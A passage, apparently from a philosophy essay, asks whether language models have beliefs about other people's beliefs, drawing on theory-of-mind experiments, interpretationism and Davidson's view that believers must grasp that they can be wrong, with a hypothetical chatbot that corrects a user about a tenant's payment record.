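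A better candidate would be a state representing that Anna believes the cup is blue, which would be mistaken if she believed something else. But Anna exists only in the story, so the experiments can't distinguish a state that is supposed to be true of her from one that only has to fit the text. There is, however, a fact about what Ana thinks. If the chatbot remembered that she distrusts T-114 and showed her the payment record before recommending the tenant, an interpretationist would have some reason to say that it believed something about her.

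These abilities matter more if Davidson was right that believers must understand that they can be wrong, since a system that couldn't separate what someone thinks from what is true could hardly understand that. But recognising Anna's mistake is easier than allowing for one's own. In Steele and colleagues' experiments, the text states what is real, so the model can succeed without allowing for errors in its own version of the facts. The chatbot that corrects Ana relies on T-114's record, and if a clerk had entered another tenant's payments there by mistake, Ana could be right.
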